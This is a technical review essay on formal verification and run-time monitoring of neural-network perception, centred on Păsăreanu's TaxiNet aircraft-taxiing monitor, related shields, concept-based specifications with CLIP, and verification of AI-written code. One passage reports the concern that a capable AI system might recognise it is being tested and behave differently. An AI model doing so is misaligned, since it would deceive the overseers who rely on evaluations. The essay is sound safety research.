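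They therefore replace the proof with a run-time monitor, a program that checks the sequence of network outputs and triggers a safe stop when the outputs break the assumption. Unlike a run-time guard, which checks each image separately, the monitor checks each estimate together with earlier ones. It uses the estimates-only assumption because the true state is not available during operation.

The TaxiNet monitor starts in a state that permits all nine estimates. If an estimate makes the controller turn right, the monitor moves to a state that permits only the three estimates that lead to a left turn. Any other estimate triggers an abort before the controller can act on it. PRISM confirmed that the monitored model never exceeds either safety limit, and within the model this holds however inaccurate the network's estimates are.

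In Păsăreanu's words, the monitor is "safe but prevents the system to operate". Her group used a probabilistic abstraction of the camera and network to calculate the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft. Over long horizons, this probability approaches 1 for both networks they compared, though more slowly for the more accurate one. With the error rates in the appendix, the monitor stops the aircraft after about 15 estimates on average.

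In the model, each of these stops replaces a command that would have broken a safety limit, so the probability of a stop equals the probability that the aircraft would have failed without the monitor. The monitor does not make such commands rarer, so the aircraft still needs an accurate network to be useful. Engineers also still need representative test images to predict how often it will stop. Distribution shift cannot break the safety guarantee in the model, but it can make the aircraft stop far more often than engineers expected.

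### Stopping distance and wind

The proof covers the system only until the monitor raises the alarm. What happens next depends on the "safe fail state" in Păsăreanu's slides, which is not part of the model. The alarm may come when the aircraft is right of centre and heading right, and in the model one more step straight ahead takes it off the taxiway. The brakes or the pilot must therefore act within a single step, and someone has to show separately that they can. Stopping is an option for a taxiing aircraft but not for one in flight.

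The guarantee also depends on the models of the controller and the aircraft. The pessimistic analysis covers disturbances that affect the camera or the network, such as glare, but not those that move the aircraft, although Păsăreanu states on a slide that it "accounts for all possible perturbations in the environment, distribution shifts, etc." In the published model, each command has exactly one result in each state, and there is no wind or slippery surface.

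The monitor relies on this more heavily than its description suggests. Its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. The match holds at finer resolutions too. With 303 combinations, two are unreachable, and the assumption has 301 states. The monitor works by dead reckoning, calculating a position from a known start and the movements since then. It uses each estimate to work out which command will follow and where that command will take the aircraft, but never as evidence of where the aircraft is.

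The proof therefore does not cover a gust of wind, which could push a centred aircraft to the right and turn it the same way. If the network then wrongly reports "centre, straight", the monitor accepts the estimate, the controller goes straight, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway without an alarm. If the network correctly reports "right of centre, heading right", the controller turns left, and the monitor calculates that the aircraft is now on the left side of the taxiway. When the network then correctly reports "right of centre, straight", the monitor stops the aircraft unnecessarily.

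If the camera were covered and the network always reported "centre, straight", its reports would always satisfy the assumption. In the model this is harmless, because an aircraft that starts in the centre and goes straight stays there. On a real taxiway, even without a gust, a slight drift would eventually take the aircraft over the edge.

Engineers could add wind to the model, since the method allows a command to have several possible results, but the estimates-only monitor would then become very strict. Suppose a gust could leave a centred aircraft either right of centre and heading right, or left of centre and heading left. The aircraft would have to turn left in the first case and right in the second. No estimate would be safe in both, so the monitor would have to stop the aircraft at the next step. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that another sensor might supply the true state, which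 would allow the less restrictive assumption, but the guarantee would then depend on that sensor.

### Shields, contracts and corrections

Shielding, a related technique, restricts a controller to actions that keep the system safe. Păsăreanu and her co-authors argue that their monitor can prevent errors earlier than a shield can, because it checks the network's outputs, while a shield checks the controller's actions. This advantage is small for TaxiNet, since each estimate leads to one fixed command. A shield has the advantage that it can block one action and leave others available.

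Many shields require the system's true state as input. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), which Păsăreanu co-wrote, removed this requirement for the taxiing aircraft. It uses conformal prediction, which makes the network return a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. The aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state than with shields designed for perfect perception.

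They aim for a weaker guarantee than the one for the monitored model, namely that after a permitted action a safe way to continue very probably exists, provided perception is perfect from then on. The guarantee also requires the calibration images to be representative of those seen in operation. Scarbro and Mangal point out that changing the controller can break this condition, although it does not change the error rates for each state. A system with a shield still needs a safe stop, because in some states the shield permits no action. Scarbro and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the system then aborts or returns to manual control.

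The interval-based shield that Scarbro and Mangal proposed in 2026 combines dead reckoning with the estimates, which it treats as evidence of where the vehicle is. Its model allows random movement, so it could include gusts if engineers knew their probabilities.

Another approach is to measure how often the unproved premise holds. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), divided a vehicle's possible states into small regions. For each region, they used data to find the network's typical estimate and computed how far an estimate could differ from it without making the system unsafe. They proved the system safe for all estimates within these limits, then counted how often the real network stayed within them. In a simulated lane-keeping task, it did so more than 90 per cent of the time in some regions, but very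 rarely near the centre of the lane. The vehicle is in little danger there, but the safety condition requires that its deviation never grow, which leaves almost no room for error.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as the probability that the system is safe. Păsăreanu and her co-authors object, correctly, that the method gives no strong guarantee for the whole system. But Păsăreanu's team cannot prove the second premise either, and can enforce it only by stopping the aircraft. The method of Hsieh and colleagues, by contrast, shows developers where the network falls short.

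Later work from Mitra's group tries to keep the vehicle moving. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, start from perception contracts. A contract gives, for each true state, a set of estimates that must include everything the network returns and must keep the system safe. As in Păsăreanu's work, the obstacle is that the true state is unknown during operation. They therefore reverse the contract by learning from data which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them.

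Miao and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated cruise control in different weather conditions, using 45 scenarios where the original system had violated safety. It prevented the violation in 33 (73 per cent), and journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. They attribute the remaining failures to learned sets that did not fully cover the network's errors. The correction lets the vehicle keep driving, but safety again depends on how well the data represent road conditions.

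## Combining kinds of evidence, and stating properties in human terms, 2024 to 2026

Every guarantee in Păsăreanu's work on TaxiNet depends on something its method cannot check. The failure probabilities need representative images, and the monitor needs an accurate model of how the aircraft moves. In February 2025, researchers compared such methods at a workshop of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania. Păsăreanu was one of four discussion leads. The group's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), has a chapter on safety analysis that covers four kinds of evidence:

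| Method | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | The property holds in every case the model allows | Very large systems, properties nobody can write as a formula, and anything outside the assumptions about the environment |
| Probabilistic verification | How likely the property is to hold, sometimes with a confidence interval | Rare events and changes in the distribution of inputs |
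| Run-time checking | Whether the system has followed a rule so far in this run | Errors that only someone who knows the true state could see |
| Testing and simulation | Real failures, and correct behaviour in the cases tried | All other cases |

A run-time check has no correct answer to compare against, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as the neuron activity patterns that TaxiNet's run-time guard checks for.

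Tests come with correct answers, but there is no accepted way to measure whether there are enough tests. For ordinary software, testers can measure how much of the code their tests execute. That measure is almost useless for a neural network, because a single image passes through nearly all of its arithmetic. Counting trouble-free hours or miles gives less assurance than it seems to. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a vehicle that fails exactly that often still has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. Ruling out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without an intervention, and the result no longer applies if conditions change.

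Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous image in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both miss the same image only once in 10,000, but if glare causes both to miss the same images, the combination may still miss one in a hundred. TaxiNet's run-time guard and its table of error rates both come from labelled images, so an unfamiliar kind of weather could invalidate both. The monitor from 2023 depends on the model of the aircraft's movement, which makes it a better complement to either. Rain could still undermine both kinds of method at once, because it can blur the camera's view and make the taxiway slippery, so that the aircraft moves differently from the model.

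The workshop participants also found it difficult to use probabilistic guarantees in arguments about larger systems. A conventional proof assumes that each component always meets its specification, and a network that meets it 99 per cent of the time violates that assumption.

They also worried that designing for exaggerated worst cases could make a system overly cautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes hard at every ambiguous shadow risks being hit from behind. The TaxiNet monitor, which often stops the aircraft, keeps it within its two safety limits, but those limits do not cover the danger of a stopped aircraft blocking others.

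### Evidence for aviation certification

Păsăreanu and her co-authors presented their 2023 TaxiNet results partly as evidence for regulators. They also presented the generated assumptions as a way to draw up requirements. Neither paper reports that a regulator has accepted such evidence.

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) note in *Fighting AI with AI* that DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software, was not designed for neural networks but remains mandatory for all the conventional safety-critical software around them. They expect guidance for the networks to come from G-34, a working group of the standards body SAE. The workshop report also lists a roadmap for AI safety assurance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a joint European and American taxonomy of AI in aviation. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a talk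 abstract on the site of the security-research network SoS-VO, says that certification authorities have now released guidance on machine learning and that formal verification is emerging as a promising way to comply with it.

DO-178C requires developers to derive tests from requirements and trace each test to its requirement. The assumptions generated for TaxiNet could serve as such requirements, since testers can check labelled images against them. Moving part of the safety argument out of the network and into the monitor also has a practical advantage, because the monitor is a small conventional program and the existing rules can apply to it in full.

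The assumptions and the failure probabilities also do not show whether the test images represent the airports and weather the aircraft will meet, or how many images are enough.

### Turning a concept into a formula

The assumptions specify which estimates are acceptable, but not what the network should recognise in an image. Păsăreanu addressed this in *Through the Looking Glass*, her 2025 keynote at the verification conference CAV. In the abstract, she proposes using "human-understandable abstractions" to interpret, analyse and even shape a network's internal representations.

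Her main example for perception comes from Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, which she co-wrote. Their specification language allows an engineer to write requirements like this one for an image classifier:

metallic and wheels and not ears ⟹ truck or car

A computer can check this only if it has a mathematical definition of "metallic". Mangal and colleagues obtained one from CLIP, a vision-language model that learned from images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a vector, here a list of 512 numbers, and its training makes the vectors of a matching image and caption point in similar directions. The method has four steps:

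1. Write several captions for a concept, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average their CLIP vectors. The direction of the average represents the concept.
2. Divide the network under analysis into an encoder, which turns pixels into a vector, and a head, which turns that vector into a class.
3. Learn a matrix M and an offset d so that, for each training image, Mz + d comes as close as possible to CLIP's vector, where z is the encoder's vector.
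4. Compare the direction of the converted vector with those of two concepts. The predicate "wheels > ears" is true if the vector is closer in direction to "wheels" than to "ears".

The comparison uses cosines of angles, which are not linear, but the length of the image's vector appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving a linear inequality. The head of the network they studied was also linear, so a solver could check a whole region of vectors at once.

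As a small example, suppose the vector has only two numbers, z₁ for wheels and z₂ for ears, and the network outputs "truck" whenever 2z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0. The property to prove is that "truck" implies wheels > ears, or z₁ > z₂. If z₁ lies between 2 and 3 and z₂ between 0 and 1, the property always holds. If both can lie anywhere between 0 and 3, it fails. At z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = 3, the network outputs "truck" although "ears" is twice as strong as "wheels". This is the largest violation in the region, and the solver returns its size.

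### What the proofs covered

Mangal and colleagues tested the method on ResNet18, an image classifier, using RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. The classifier was right on 96.73 per cent of the test images. The photographs are labelled for 18 attributes, from which the researchers derived 522 predicates. Trucks, for example, have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, and each relevant attribute should be stronger than each irrelevant one, which gives 72 predicates. The researchers attempted proofs only for predicates that held on more than 95 per cent of the training images.

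For each class, they defined a box by taking the smallest and largest value of each of the 512 numbers among the images that the network assigned to that class. They also built smaller boxes by grouping images with similar patterns of neuron activity, a technique from their earlier work on property inference. The solver took at most a few seconds per property.

Speed was no longer the obstacle, but the results were weak. For trucks and cars, all the properties held in only three of the 21 smaller boxes that the researchers reported on, and each of those three contained a single point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold "only in small regions", as with local robustness. Many violations may not be real faults, because a box also contains combinations of numbers that no photograph would produce.

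Even a successful proof depends on what CLIP has learned. If CLIP's direction for "metallic" also reflects something else, such as shininess, the proof is about that mixture. Mangal and colleagues checked CLIP's concepts on test images and found most of them reliable for trucks, except "text". The proof also requires the learned conversion to preserve the relevant information, and the conversion accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's vectors. Engineers can measure how well both conditions hold, which they cannot do for a requirement that nobody has formalised. But the evidence is statistical and comes from photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers left safety-critical applications to future work.

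### Checking concepts during operation

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), Hu, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the same predicates as a run-time check. They compared every pair of concepts and recorded, for each class, which predicates usually held when the network was right and which usually held when it was wrong. The check flagged a new image if it matched the profile for wrong answers more closely than the profile for right ones.

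The check worked fairly well against deliberate attacks. For three common attacks, it detected 68 to 74 per cent of the altered images and wrongly flagged 5 to 21 per cent of the unaltered ones. It detected under 10 per cent of images from a fourth attack, but that attack rarely fooled the network.

The check was much less useful against ordinary mistakes. In their introduction, Hu and colleagues give a detection accuracy of about 80 per cent for both kinds of error, but in their results table the check caught only 16.3 per cent of misclassifications overall and flagged 4.9 per cent of correct answers. That means about 7 mistakes caught and 59 false alarms on the quarter of the test images set aside for this experiment. The detection rates for single classes are higher, such as 80 per cent for trucks, but each rests on a handful of mistakes. For horses, the check flagged 92 per cent of the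 correct answers. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor overall result to the small number of mistakes available for building the profiles, a problem that grows as networks become more accurate.

Comparing ResNet18's answers with CLIP's would have exposed far more of the mistakes. CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 test images that ResNet18 got wrong, or 89 per cent. The researchers considered CLIP too demanding to run during operation.

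They also used CLIP to find out whether a mistake came from the encoder or the head. If CLIP recognises an image directly but not from the converted vector, they attribute the mistake to the encoder. In the 2024 paper, the same pattern had served as evidence that the conversion itself was imperfect, and either explanation may be right in a given case. They tested the method by deliberately damaging the network. It correctly identified the encoder as the source in 91 per cent of cases and the head in 98 per cent. But when they damaged only one block inside the encoder, it wrongly identified the head in 72 per cent.

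### From an English requirement to a monitor

Mavridou and colleagues proposed connecting such concepts to written requirements. Their example is an experimental NASA rover that must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. Because this requirement is ambiguous, a language model rewrites it as several candidates in a restricted form of English, each with only one possible reading. The engineer then sees concrete scenarios in which the candidates differ and accepts or rejects each one. Another tool translates the remaining candidate into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and then into a monitor.

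The monitor checks whether the rover is on the path and whether it has met the cone. It uses CLIP to compare each camera image with a caption, and treats the caption as true if the similarity exceeds 0.4. Here CLIP runs during operation, which Hu and colleagues had ruled out eight months earlier.

The proposal sensibly uses language models where a person or a formal tool can check their output. But CLIP's judgement of the images has no such check, and the threshold of 0.4 becomes part of the specification. If CLIP mistakes an orange bin for the cone, the monitor reports success. Mavridou and colleagues call their work a "research idea paper" and demonstrate the monitor on one short sequence of images.

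*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), which Păsăreanu co-wrote, proposes axioms for judging whether a description of a network's internal algorithm is valid. Its case study is a two-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in today's language models, trained to decide whether logical formulas with up to five variables can be true. Such a formula has at most 32 combinations of true and false values, so a person could check the network's answers by hand, and nothing comparable is possible for a frontier model.

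### Code written by AI

Păsăreanu holds that AI-written code needs at least as much evidence as code written by people. In *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) argue that AI software engineers must earn at least as much trust as human engineers. They see an opportunity in agents that combine a language model with program-analysis tools, because the tools can check what the model writes.

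In January 2025 she organised a meeting on this subject in Shonan, Japan, with Abhik Roychoudhury and Adish Singla. Its 28 participants included Trung Pham of the FAA, who spoke about certifying software components. In *Trusted Automated Programming*, Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla (2025) list the questions they set for the meeting, including what evidence should be enough to accept AI-written code into a project and whether the criteria should be stricter than for human code. They also considered a loop in which a language model writes a program, a verifier looks for a case where it fails, and the model uses that case to try again. In the discussion on testing and verification, Păsăreanu was among those who stressed the importance of verification.

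Her older methods suit this problem better than they suit perception. The loop requires a proof only about the program the language model produces, not about the model itself, and a program has exact rules of execution. But someone still has to specify what the program should do. Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla acknowledge that software engineers are reluctant to write formal specifications and that large systems usually lack them.

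This has become a main line of her research. The online bibliography *Corina Pasareanu* lists papers from 2026 on the security of generated code and on programs that run several processes at once, as well as a journal version of the opinion piece. She has also continued the earlier work. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, April 2026) presents a tool that extracts rules from neuron activity, with uses in proof, run-time monitoring and repair.

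### Two more ambitious programmes

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want much more from formal methods. They argue that developers should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee for any AI system above a certain level of risk. The guarantee needs a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

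The TaxiNet analysis has the same three parts: a model of the aircraft, two safety limits and a model checker. Dalrymple and colleagues don't insist on certainty either, since their definition also accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm. They differ from Păsăreanu mainly in what they expect people to be able to model and specify. Their world model should cover every future effect relevant to safety, whereas her group avoided modelling even one camera and its surroundings. Her specification comes from the width of a taxiway, but theirs might require a definition of "harm", which they concede is hard to formalise.

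Dalrymple and colleagues also have a stronger reason to distrust tests. A highly capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so good results would not carry over to real use. TaxiNet cannot do this, so its tests raise only the usual concern about whether the images are representative. The combination of tests and proofs that the NSF workshop recommended may therefore be adequate for a taxiing aircraft but not for the systems Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. Where exact modelling is impossible, they prefer a world model that overestimates what could happen. This keeps a proof sound, but the workshop participants feared it could produce overly cautious systems.

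Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois is more optimistic about applying formal methods to today's largest models. He rejects the common view that these methods are too rigid or unscalable for such models in the abstract of his June 2026 keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (Singh, 2026). He describes methods that certify properties such as secure code generation and a low risk of catastrophic conversations, and others for building agents that provably obey formal constraints. He promises "stronger generalization guarantees" than benchmarks or red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures).

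Singh's guarantees concern the frontier model or agent itself, while Păsăreanu mostly seeks guarantees for what surrounds a network or for the code it writes. The NSF workshop participants thought strong formal bounds on language models would be difficult to achieve in practice. The abstract gives no figures to show how far Singh has overcome this difficulty. A guarantee that generalises from sampled conversations would also depend on how well the samples represent real use.

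Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, take a view closer to Păsăreanu's. They see severe problems of scale and specification in verifying large models directly, and propose instead that such models assist a system without controlling it. In their design, a monitor watches the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when it detects danger. That would supply the safe fallback missing from the TaxiNet proof, provided the monitor detects the danger in time. They list how to combine the resulting proofs, test results and run-time records into one argument as an unsolved problem.
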